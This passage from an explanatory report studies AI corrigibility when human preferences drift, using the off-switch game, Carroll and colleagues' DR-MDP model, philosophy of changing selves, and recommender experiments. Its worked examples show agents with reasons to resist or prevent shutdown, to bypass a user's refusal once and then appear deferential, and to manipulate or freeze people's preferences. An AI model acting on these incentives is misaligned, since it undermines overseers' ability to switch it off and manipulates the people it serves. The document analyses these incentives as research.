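Neth accepts that Rob may refuse to defer when it has good reason to distrust the answer, provided its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game appealed to researchers because it seemed to spare them from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also acknowledges that a prior known to both human and robot is unlikely in real applications. These initial beliefs include a belief about the rate of drift, so designers who rely on drift to keep an agent deferential have to get that rate roughly right.

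## A shutdown order from someone who may change their mind

Even an agent that knew exactly how a person's preferences change would still have to decide which preferences to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

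The assistant cannot obey both instructions, and learning more about Alice won't help, since it may already know what she wanted then and what she wants now. The deference incentive Δ doesn't determine which instruction to follow either, because it compares her judgement with the agent's on the assumption that an action has a single value to her, but this action's value to her has changed.

People sometimes want an earlier decision to bind them. Carroll and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied people who cannot keep to plans they endorse and so ask someone else to enforce them. An AI assistant could be a good enforcer because it can commit itself to a plan, but they note that this works only if the person cannot switch it off. Alice would therefore have to give up some later control over the assistant to make it a reliable enforcer.

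### What the order reveals

In the off-switch game, a rational human who presses the switch shows that U is negative, and U covers everything at stake. When her preferences θ drift, her order may show only that she wants the agent off now.

The following example is not from the literature. In round t, having the agent on is worth θ_t to the person, and having it off is worth 0. Her preference returns to a long-run mean of 0.5 with ρ = 0.9, so half of any departure disappears in about 7 rounds. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward t rounds from now counts for 0.99^t of its value. In round 0, θ is −1, and she orders the agent to shut down permanently.

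By today's preferences, every round with the agent on is worth −1, and staying on is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 in total. An agent with this objective, the initial reward, has every reason to obey. But her preference in round t will on average be 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.9^t, which is positive from round 11 onwards. By the preferences she will have at each time, which the real-time reward uses, staying on is worth

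0.5/(1 − 0.99) − 1.5/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 50 − 13.8 ≈ 36.

Permanent shutdown is worth 0, so an agent with this second objective has reason to resist it, even though she has correctly reported what she wants today and the agent knows it. Today's preference has only about 9 per cent of the weight in the real-time calculation, and the long-run mean has the rest. The agent would favour permanent shutdown only if today's θ were below about −5.

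The result depends on how long her dislike lasts and how far ahead the agent looks. If the half-life of a departure were more than about 34 rounds, or the discount factor were 0.95 or lower, the agent would prefer to shut down under either objective.

An agent that always served today's preferences would be no safer in general than one that served her preferences at each time, because each has reason to resist shutdown in some cases where the other doesn't. Suppose instead that she values the agent at 1 today but her long-run mean is −0.5. Staying on is worth 100 by today's preferences and −36 by her preferences at each time. After about 11 rounds she will probably want to switch the agent off, and an agent that still serves her initial preferences will then have reason to stop her.

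### Why it matters that she can restart the agent

In the original example, the agent resists shutdown because the human would lose all the later rounds in which she would want it on. Suppose instead that her order only pauses the agent and she can end the pause at any time. If her preference follows its average path, she restarts the agent in round 11.

| What happens | Value by today's preferences | Value by her preferences at each time |
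|---|---|---|
| The agent stays on | −100 | 36 |
| It shuts down permanently | 0 | 0 |
| It pauses until round 11 | −90 | 41 |

An agent with the real-time objective now prefers to obey, because the pause removes only the rounds in which she would have been worse off with the agent on. Pausing therefore scores about 5 higher than staying on.

Random changes in her preference make the switch even more valuable. If θ also fluctuates around its average path, with a long-run variance of 1, staying on is still worth 36. A switch she can use in both directions is worth about 62, because she turns the agent off whenever she dislikes having it on and turns it back on when she doesn't. This figure comes from numerical summation and assumes that she never errs. The agent could do as well alone only if it tracked her preference as accurately as she can. When shutdown is reversible, exogenous drift gives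 the agent a reason to leave her in control of the switch.

The agent must also expect her to restart it. On the average path, it would do better to stay on if it thought the pause had more than about an 11 per cent chance of becoming permanent, or if it expected her not to restart it until after round 30. The pause could become permanent if someone deleted the only copy of the agent while it was off, or if she forgot about it.

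An opportunity can also expire during a pause. If someone pauses a garden robot in a drought and restarts it in the autumn, the plants will already be dead. The pause has the same effect on those plants as a permanent shutdown, so a robot that foresaw this would have the same reason to resist. Disobedience can be just as irreversible. If she tells the robot not to cut down a tree and it obeys, it can still cut the tree down if she changes her mind, but if it ignores her, she can't get the tree back.

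A pause leaves the conflict unresolved for an agent that serves only today's preferences. The agent will shut down willingly, but by its standard every round after she restarts it is worth −1, so it has reason to make the shutdown permanent or to refuse when she asks it to resume. In the reversed example, where she likes the agent now but will later dislike it, such an agent would resist even a pause.

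### When the agent predicts her preferences better than she does

The person in the example may care about her whole future as much as the agent does but not know that she will later want it back. In that case, she and the agent have the same goal but different information.

The partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues models this situation. The game starts in a randomly chosen state of the world, and the human and the assistant each receive an observation that may reveal only part of it. They then play the off-switch game as before, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead.

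In a variant of the earlier file-deletion example, the person's computer runs one of three versions of an operating system, and the assistant has one of two types of code. All six combinations are equally likely, and only the assistant can see which type of code it has. Running the code gives the payoffs in the table, and not running it gives 0.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
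| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant's best policy is then to always wait, and she allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running type A code immediately and waiting only with type B. She can then infer that any code it asks about is type B, so she blocks it on version 1.0 and allows it on the others. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant still always waited.

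Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's, the pair can do as well as possible with an assistant that always waits. An assistant that never waits can do as well for the pair if the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's. The better-informed player only needs to know whatever is relevant in the other's observation.

In the second case, the agent predicts a person's preferences better than she does. Suppose that θ is −1 today, as before, but that its long-run mean is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. (The example is again this text's own.) Both of them know today's θ, but only the agent, which has watched her for years, knows the mean. Staying on is worth 36 if the mean is 0.5 and −55 if it is −0.5. She averages the two to get −9, so she orders a permanent shutdown, and the agent learns nothing new from her order. The pair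 get 0 if the agent always obeys, and 18 on average if it decides by itself, because it then stays on only when the mean is 0.5.

The agent could override her without being very sure of its forecast. If it assigns a probability of just over 60 per cent to a mean of 0.5, staying on looks better to it than permanent shutdown, and it would override her while accepting an almost 40 per cent chance that it was wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent interprets its evidence correctly. An agent with the wrong model of drift could be confident that her preferences will recover when they won't.

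A better-informed agent could tell her what it knows. Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant can communicate its entire observation, the pair can again do as well as possible even if the assistant always defers. In the example, the agent would only have to tell her the long-run mean, and she would then make the same decision it would have made. But she would have to believe the agent, and people have reason to be suspicious of an agent that argues against its own shutdown.

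Partial communication is less reliable. In some games, letting the assistant send one more message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to wait. More information can lead such a person to worse decisions, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

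If the switch is reversible, nobody has to predict what she will want, because she can act on her preferences when the time comes. If the mean is 0.5, she pauses the agent and restarts it in round 11, for a value of 41. If the mean is −0.5, she never restarts it, for a value of 0. The average is about 20, slightly more than the 18 the agent achieves when it knows the mean exactly but must choose between staying on and shutting down permanently.

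### Whose preferences should count

Suppose, however, that she orders a permanent shutdown even though she knows she will later want the agent back. Neither player lacks information, so the question is whether her present preferences should outweigh her later ones. Philosophers have discussed this mainly as a question about how people should choose for themselves.

Derek Parfit set out two of the main answers. Carroll and colleagues summarize his present-aim theory as the view that a rational person acts on her present aims and gives no special weight to aims she will have later. They consider this roughly equivalent to the initial reward. Under the self-interest theory, she should do what will be best for her in the long run, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. Parfit doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment.

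Parfit's best-known case for giving authority to earlier preferences concerns a Russian nobleman. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells it with a couple named Pyotr and Anna. Pyotr, a young socialist, signs a legal document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants who work it. He fears he will lose his ideals with age, so he asks Anna to promise to refuse if he ever asks her to void the document. Years later, he does ask. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, which is puzzling because the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. He argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one she made the promise to.

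An assistant that reasoned like Anna would refuse to order Alice's fast food. It would also keep running when someone wanted it shut down, if that person had once made it promise to ignore any later shutdown order. Parfit's argument therefore supports obeying a shutdown order only if the person gave the order before changing their mind.

Pettigrew prefers a compromise that treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and bases her decisions on a weighted average of their utilities. In a later essay, he compares such a person to a corporate entity. The person may give more weight to selves that are more closely connected to her present one, through shared memories and beliefs or similar values. This view is attractive because her preferences at a single moment don't determine decisions about her whole life, but she can still care less about a future self whose values she would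 reject.

Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, who can join a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to effective charities when he retires. The decision is binding, and Fernando knows that by then he will want to keep the money for his children. Pettigrew concludes that he should probably join, because his retired self's values are far from his current ones and so have less weight. The retired Fernando could not prevail just by wanting the money more, because that would move his values further away and reduce their weight again.

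The weights can also favour the future. Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. By her present values, a police career is worth 2 and a conservation career 6, but if she joined the police she would come to value that life at 18. On these figures she should join if her future self has more than a quarter of the weight. In the first shutdown example, an agent that averaged the two verdicts, −100 and 36, would favour staying on only if the later preferences had more than about 73 per cent of the weight. (This is a rough application of Pettigrew's method, not a calculation of his.)

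Carroll and colleagues point out that even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans if a person reassesses them at every decision. Arif Ahmed makes a similar objection to weights based on psychological connection. We lose many memories within an hour and keep the rest for years, so our connection to our future selves falls steeply at first and slowly afterwards. Someone who discounted the future this way could make a series of choices that each looked good at the time but together left her with less of everything she wanted. Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation does not make her irrational. The inconsistency is a practical problem for an AI agent, which might agree to a pause and later object to it without having learned anything new.

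Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, gives the clearest argument for a person's later preferences. Suppose you know that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. Bykvist answers that how you feel about a life while leading it counts, and how you would have felt about it had you never led it does not. This is plausible because the choice goes well or badly for the person who has to live with it. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with the solution in its broadest form. But the standard is hard to state. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns of incoherence if we accept both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us.

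In the first shutdown example, Bykvist's view supports the real-time figures, so it favours a pause over staying on, and staying on over permanent shutdown. Pettigrew shows that an agent can't justify staying on just by predicting that she will be glad it did. Suppose you are choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one and have no preference now. After the bleak one you will feel low, but you will think the cheerful one would have been even worse. After the cheerful one you will be happy with your choice. You will be glad whichever you read, yet the cheerful one is clearly better for you. Predicting that someone will be glad afterwards also leaves out what they want now.

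These philosophers ask what a person should choose for herself, which does not settle whether someone else may override her choice. Alice and Pyotr each asked someone to hold them to a decision, and Fernando would be binding himself. An agent that refuses a shutdown order because it predicts the person will change her mind has no such permission. Even if Bykvist is right about what would be best for her, that gives the agent a reason to tell her what it expects and suggest a pause. Disobeying her would need further justification.

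Giving authority to later preferences also assumes that we can trust them. Carroll and colleagues question this when those preferences may result from undue influence, and they continue Alice's story to show why. Her assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end she is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

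## When the agent can influence how preferences change

Alice's preferences drifted partly because her assistant soothed her worries about her health. This is influenceable drift, meaning that it depends partly on what the agent does. An agent can only try to keep up with exogenous drift, but when it can influence the drift, it may achieve its own objective better by changing what the person wants or by keeping the person from changing.

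### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll and colleagues study this situation with a model they call the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. In a DR-MDP the reward parameter θ can change as well. When the agent takes action a_t, the transition function

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

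gives the probability of each combination of next state and next θ. Every θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. The model treats θ as everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges events, including her beliefs and emotions.

The agent in this model knows the current θ and how each action would change it, so a conflict between the agent and the person cannot come from uncertainty.

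To decide whether an agent influences someone, we need to know how the person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the agent does nothing in every round, and call the resulting distribution over paths of θ the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every optimal policy does so:

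P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction) for every optimal π*,

where H is the number of rounds. If even one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution alone, the objective passes the test.

The test is deliberately broad. It counts side effects, so an agent rewarded only for acting at random counts as having an incentive to influence people if random behaviour changes them. It also counts an agent that prevents change, because keeping a drifting preference fixed alters its natural evolution as much as pushing it somewhere new. The test's weak point is its baseline of inaction, which is hard to define for a news feed because the feed always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their model of a feed, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

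### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His reward in each round depends on his current state of mind and on what the system does.

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
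|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob always wants to see it, even if he recovered. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Suppose the system maximizes the real-time reward, which scores each round by Bob's preferences at the time. Doing nothing for ten rounds earns 100. Showing him conspiracy theories in every round earns −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Even over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories earns more than doing nothing, 100 against 30. Bob hates the influence at first, but his objection lowers the total only in the first round, while his later enthusiasm raises it in every round after that.

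One could object that −100 understates how bad becoming a conspiracy theorist is for Bob. Over ten rounds, the natural Bob would have to value the first exposure at below −800 to make the system leave him alone. But if he may adjust his numbers to get his way, so may the Bob who has become a conspiracy theorist, and each would keep choosing more extreme numbers in response to the other. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Their underlying point is that adding up rewards from different times assumes that a unit of reward means the same to a person before and after the change, which philosophers and economists dispute.

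The real-time reward can even favour influence that the person opposes in every state of mind. In another of their examples, the person gives inaction a reward of 5 and the influencing action 0 before being influenced, and 25 and 20 afterwards, so the influencing action is 5 worse in both states. Yet over ten rounds, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person in every round except the last earns 185. The agent therefore keeps influencing the person despite their constant objection, because the influence makes them give higher scores.

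We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe a second user, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents while tired and welcomes once energized. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but an objective that uses only the payoffs has to treat the two cases alike.

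### How the initial reward locks preferences in

Under the initial-reward objective, the agent evaluates the whole future by the user's preferences at the start. This seems to avoid the problem, since the agent gains nothing by making the user easier to please later. If Bob starts in his natural state, the agent does nothing and earns 10 in every round.

But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective makes the system show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovers by chance in a later round and no longer wants to see them, his initial preferences still assign −100 to respecting this and 100 to showing him more, so the system draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the term from discussions of value lock-in, the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society in place.

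They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie approves of and then optimizes for it over many conversations. If Charlie approves of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot has an incentive to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Periodically relearning his preferences might not help, because if the chatbot has kept him in the same frame of mind, he may express the same preferences again.

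Optimizing the initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He wouldn't pursue this without encouragement, which his AI assistant can provide. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that optimizes the initial reward would encourage him to become a poet and then keep encouraging him, even though each later round is worth −10 by his preferences at the time. With other numbers, the loss could be arbitrarily large. An assistant that used the real-time reward would leave Derek alone.

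The cases of Bob and Derek thus support opposite objectives. If Bob starts in his natural state, optimising the initial reward protects him, but optimising the real-time reward doesn't. The reverse is true for Derek.

### Why a longer future favours influence

Influencing someone often lowers the reward at first and raises it later, so it becomes more attractive as the agent plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for the real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 concerns a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two possible values of θ, in which one action permanently changes the first value to the second. If some policy earns a higher average reward per round after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

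The proof compares a one-time loss with a recurring gain. The agent needs a fixed number of rounds to reach the point where it can influence the person, and the reward it gives up in those rounds is finite. If the later advantage is more than ε per round, its total eventually exceeds any finite loss. An influence that lowered the reward by 1,000 at first and raised it by 1 per round afterwards would produce a net gain after about 1,000 rounds. Any per-round advantage is enough, however small, and the theorem places no limit on how much the person may object at first.

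The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops, but the same comparison of losses and gains applies. If the system discounts future rewards instead of stopping after a fixed number of rounds, it influences him when its discount factor is above 0.55 (calculated from the payoffs above). The agents in the previous section had a discount factor of 0.99.

A short horizon doesn't always prevent influence either. Clickbait gets a click immediately but damages the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will use it, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it.

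### Giving Bob an off switch

Neither Bob nor Diana has a switch in the published examples. The calculation below is this report's own extension of Bob's example. In each round, before showing Bob anything, the system can either ask him and accept his answer or act without asking. Bob always answers correctly according to his current preferences. The system knows all the payoffs and maximizes the real-time reward over ten rounds.

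The natural Bob refuses every time, so asking him in every round is worth 100. Acting without asking in the first round and continuing from there is worth 800. The deference incentive Δ is therefore 100 − 800 = −700.

In the off-switch game, a robot that was certain about a rational person's preferences had no reason to bypass her, and Δ was zero. Δ is negative here because Bob decides by his present preferences, while the system's objective is the real-time reward. Ten rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 by his present preferences, so he is right to refuse, but his refusal lowers the real-time reward. The system therefore has a reason to bypass him even though it doesn't doubt his honesty or his judgement about what he wants.

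The system also has to bypass Bob only once. From the second round on, he is a conspiracy theorist who says yes whenever it asks, so it can defer to him for the rest of the game without losing anything. Anyone who started observing in the second round would see the system always ask permission and accept the answer.

Uncertainty restores the incentive to defer only if Bob's answer gives the system useful information. Suppose the system doesn't know whether he is susceptible to conspiracy theories. If he isn't, trying to influence him once and then giving up is worth −100 + 90 = −10. The natural Bob refuses either way, so his refusal is no more informative about his susceptibility than the lightning that might randomly block an action in the off-switch game. The system bypasses him if it thinks the influence has more than about a 14 per cent chance of working.

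An agent that optimizes Bob's initial reward behaves no better if it starts at the wrong time. If Bob starts out natural and refuses while still natural, the agent accepts his refusal. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, recovers and then refuses, the agent overrides him, because accepting his refusal would make each round worth 200 less under his initial reward.

### What it is worth to stop the drift

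Bob's system gains by moving him to a different preference. An agent may also gain by preventing a person's preferences from changing. This matters for the hope that drift will keep agents deferential, because the uncertainty that gives an agent a reason to defer also makes it serve the person less well. An agent that can stop the drift therefore has a reason to do so.

We can quantify this reason with the Gaussian model. (The calculations in this part are again not from the literature.) Let the preference θ_t follow the same random walk as before, with q = 0.01 and r = 1. In each round, the agent chooses a number a_t, such as a room temperature, and its loss is (a_t − θ_t)². This isolates the effect of uncertainty, because every preference is equally easy to satisfy if the agent knows it. The agent's best choice is its estimate of θ_t, which gives an expected loss equal to the variance of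 its belief.

If the agent acts just after receiving each signal, the variance when it acts stays at M − q ≈ 0.095 while the drift continues, where M ≈ 0.105 is the uncertainty floor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is then 0.095/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.5.

If the agent stops the drift now, its loss in this round is still 0.095, but every later signal is about the same fixed preference. The variance after n further signals is 1/(10.5 + n), which falls to 0.049 after 10 signals and 0.009 after 100. The total loss is then

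Σ 0.99ⁿ/(10.5 + n) ≈ 2.0.

Stopping the drift therefore saves about 7.5, nearly four fifths of everything the agent would otherwise lose. It would be worth doing even if it had a one-off price equal to the losses of 78 ordinary rounds. (If the agent acts just before each signal, as it did in the earlier examples, the loss per round is 0.105 and the saving about 8.4.)

An agent that doesn't look as far ahead has less to gain, as with Bob. With a discount factor of 0.9, the saving is only about 0.35, which is less than the losses from four rounds.

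Slowing the drift also lowers the loss, but it gives the agent a reason to go further and stop the drift entirely. In the long run, halving q from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the loss per round by 0.027, and removing the other half lowers it by another 0.068. Small amounts of drift add disproportionately to the loss because the agent's variance depends on roughly the square root of q.

Once the drift stops, the incentive to defer declines as it does for any fixed preference. When the decision is close, the incentive falls from 0.13 at the uncertainty floor to 0.04 after 100 further signals. The agent could reach this point without disabling a switch or disobeying anyone.

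The agent could also reduce its losses by getting more information about the person's preferences. Receiving four equally good signals in each round instead of one would reduce its total loss by about 4.9 and leave her free to change. Whether the agent prefers this to fixing her preferences depends on how much the extra questions reduce the payoff. They reduce it in every round, whereas fixing a preference may take effort only once. If the person could tell the agent exactly what she wanted in each round, with no loss of time or attention, the agent would gain nothing by stopping the drift. It therefore has the least reason to freeze her preferences when asking her is easy and her answers are accurate. The off-switch argument also works best under these conditions.

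The model leaves out any wish the person may have to remain free to change. By its standard, she is better off with her preferences frozen, because the room is then closer to the temperature she wants. If she valued her freedom to change at more than about 0.075 per round, and the agent's objective counted this, the agent would leave her preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their formalism, which cannot directly express preferences about how one's preferences change.

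### Three motives for influence

The agent in the temperature example has a motive to make the person's preferences predictable, whether the person settles on a common taste or an unusual one. People who design learning systems can have the same motive. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how designers might influence the people who give feedback so that the preferences they express fit the model the learning algorithm assumes. Because the designers do the influencing, the paper is not evidence that an agent would develop this motive on its own.

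Bob's system has a different incentive, which is to make his preferences easy to satisfy. Stuart Russell warned of this in *Human Compatible*. Carroll and colleagues report his argument that a system that straightforwardly optimizes the satisfaction of people's future preferences will try to change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. It can do this without disliking or misunderstanding anyone, because changing the person is one way to raise the score, alongside changing the world.

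The robot's incentive to make the person like the action more can be stronger than its incentive to make her preferences predictable. In the earlier mean-reverting example with ρ = 0.99, removing all the robot's uncertainty would raise its average reward by only 0.029 per round. Raising the person's long-run liking for the action by 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of her preference, adds about 0.052 per round. A perfect veto that takes none of her time would make up for the robot's uncertainty, so the robot would gain nothing from more predictable preferences. It would still gain from making her like the action more, because she would then approve it more often.

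An agent with the initial reward has an incentive to protect the person's earlier preference, but it doesn't always have to influence her to do so. If it controls everything that matters, it can ignore her new wishes and keep serving the old ones. If her later self could interfere, for example by using an off switch, the agent has a reason to stop her from changing.

The reversed shutdown example from the previous section shows how large this reason can be. The person likes having the agent on today, but on the average path she will want to switch it off for good in round 11. By today's preferences, the rounds before that are worth about 10.5 in total. If the agent can hold her at today's preference, she never presses the switch and the total is 100. An agent that would gain from resisting shutdown can gain as much by making sure that nobody orders one. (In this case an agent with the real-time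 reward would also want to hold her still, because she currently likes having it on.)

Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game that illustrates both of the last two motives. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person enjoys carrying onions to the pot, serving finished dishes or some mixture of the two. The more she does either task, the more she enjoys it. Each soup needs three onions but is served only once, so someone who loves handling onions has more to enjoy. If she initially cares only about serving, a robot with the real-time reward has reason to block the plates until she starts carrying onions and learns to like it. A robot with the initial reward has reason to keep her away from the onions, even when carrying one would help with the soup, in case she starts to enjoy it. These are thought experiments, not results from a trained robot, but in both cases the robot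 could influence her preferences just by getting in her way.

### The dispute over manipulated learning

The agents above know what the person wants and change it. Stuart Armstrong has long argued that agents that learn preferences have a related incentive to manipulate what they learn. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* raises the same concern about settings with several agents. Armstrong's critics reply that a properly designed assistance agent, which learns by Bayes' rule, would have no such incentive.

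A delivery robot scenario from the debate, with numbers added here, illustrates the disagreement. The robot doesn't know whether a customer wants a parcel at home or at the office and considers both equally likely. A correct delivery is worth 10 at home and 8 at the office, because the office takes more energy to reach. A delivery to the wrong place is worth 0. The robot can ask the customer and follow her answer, pressure her into saying "home", or make her answer at random. The value of each plan depends on how her answer relates to what she wants.

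| Robot's plan | Her answer defines the right place | Her answer is evidence of a fixed wish | Her wish itself changes to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and follow the answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Make her say "home" | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Make her answer at random | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |

If the designers tell the robot that whatever she says is right, its best plan is to pressure her. If her answer is only evidence of a wish she already has, the robot learns nothing by pressuring her, because it knows she would have said "home" whatever she wanted. It then delivers to the wrong place half the time.

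In the first case, the robot can raise the probability of "home" from one half to certainty whenever it likes. This violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Armstrong calls a learning process unriggable if no choice of actions can shift its result on average. *Reward function learning: the learning process* explains that an agent with such a process values its options as if it had a single ordinary reward function.

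Unriggable learning still permits the random answer, since the average belief stays at one half. If her answer defines the right place, the robot scores as much from a coin toss as from listening to her, and would prefer the toss if asking her properly took any time. To rule this out, the process must also be uninfluenceable. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* defines this as the reward being equivalent to one that the initial state of the world already determines. The agent can then discover the answer but cannot help produce it. *reward function learning the value function* compares this to looking up what is right on a read-only list.

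In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that an agent given a set of possible preferences and told to update also needs an assumption that connects behaviour to preferences. CIRL assumes that people know their true reward and pursue it more or less rationally. An agent that trusted this assumption and could predict that someone would ask for more heroin after a first dose might conclude that supplying heroin would best satisfy the person's preferences.

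Replying in the comments, Rohin Shah agrees that if one component estimates the reward and another acts to maximize the estimate, the acting component would learn to trick the estimator. But in an assistance game, he argues, a single agent does both jobs and maximizes the reward it expects under its initial beliefs. Rigging is never optimal for this agent, because deceiving itself about the true reward cannot increase how much of that reward it gets. The agent might still learn the wrong reward because of a bad assumption, and act on it. For example, it might give someone heroin to see whether they like it and misread the result, but it would not do so in order to be misled.

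Armstrong was not satisfied, because the person receives heroin either way. If the agent can already predict the request, it doesn't need the experiment, and under the assumption it was given, its plan isn't a trick. His argument is then more about an agent with false assumptions about people than one that manipulates its own learning. Researchers looking for flaws in CIRL found a similar case. A builder agent can hide defects in a house, and it assumes that the owner would reject the house if she minded. She accepts the house because she never notices the defects, and the agent gradually concludes that she likes being deceived. The learning process isn't rigged in Shah's sense, but that would matter little to the owner.

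Another critic of Armstrong generalizes this reply. If the agent understands that its actions affect what people say, it will not treat words it has forced out of them as evidence. If it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to force them. On this view, manipulated learning requires one of two design mistakes. Either the designers dictate how the agent should react to each observation, instead of giving it a model of how preferences cause behaviour, or they give it a model in which its actions affect people's preferences. The critic thought nobody would make either mistake.

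A model with influenceable drift does the second, and this is not a modelling error, because people do change in response to what others do to them. The last column of the table describes this case. Persuading the customer to want home delivery is worth 10, the same as pressuring her when her answer defines the right place, but the robot no longer has any false beliefs. It correctly predicts that she will want the parcel at home. Conservation of expected evidence does not prevent the robot from changing her wishes, because it constrains only what the robot believes about them.

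Shah acknowledges that his reply has the same limit. The reward has to be fixed within a single episode of an assistance game, so the game cannot represent someone who at first doesn't want heroin and later does. He grants that this may happen in the real world, and that the agent's policy would then be suboptimal. Adding drift to keep the agent uncertain removes the assumption of a fixed reward. If the drift is exogenous, his argument still holds, because the agent still cannot control the path of θ and there is still a fixed fact about what the person will want in each round. If the agent can influence the drift, what the person will want depends partly on the agent's choices, and its objective has to specify whether it may make those choices for its own convenience.

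## What trained systems show about shifting the people they serve

Bob's system had complete information about the payoffs and how he would change, so it could calculate that influencing him was worthwhile. A real recommender or chatbot would have to learn such a strategy in training. In 2022 and 2024, researchers trained systems on simulated users and observed what the systems did to them. These simulations can show that optimisation produces influence, but the simulated users respond only as the designers assumed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how real people changed over days or weeks of talking to chatbots. They did not train the chatbots on those people's reactions, so the trials don't show whether a chatbot would learn to exploit those reactions.

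None of these systems is an assistance agent. They have no explicit belief about θ and do not value a person's answer as information about it, so the results are evidence about influence but provide little direct evidence about the deference incentive Δ.

### Recommenders trained on simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. Each user's preference is a direction, measured in degrees, and the user values items close to that direction more. In each round, the recommender offers a selection and the user picks an item. The user's preference then shifts somewhat towards tastes the user expects the recommender to serve well.

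All users' preferences started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less erratically when their preferences were near two other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. The table gives the total value of the chosen items by three standards. The third uses the preferences people would have developed under random recommendations, the researchers' stand-in for having no recommender.

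| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, trained on a learned model of users | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |

The long-run recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users chose were worth almost nothing by their initial preferences. It had made users' preferences cluster around a single direction, while under random recommendations they stayed more varied and drifted the opposite way. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less.

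The recommender in the last row trained only on a model of the simulated users, which the researchers had fitted to 7,500 records of past interactions. It still produced the shift, so a system can exploit preference drift without an exact model of how the drift works.

Here the users' preferences shifted towards something easier to satisfy because the users had become more predictable. This weakens the hope that drift will sustain uncertainty, since the recommender did better by removing the unpredictability. But Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive, and they note that not all real settings will be like this.

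### Chatbots trained on simulated feedback

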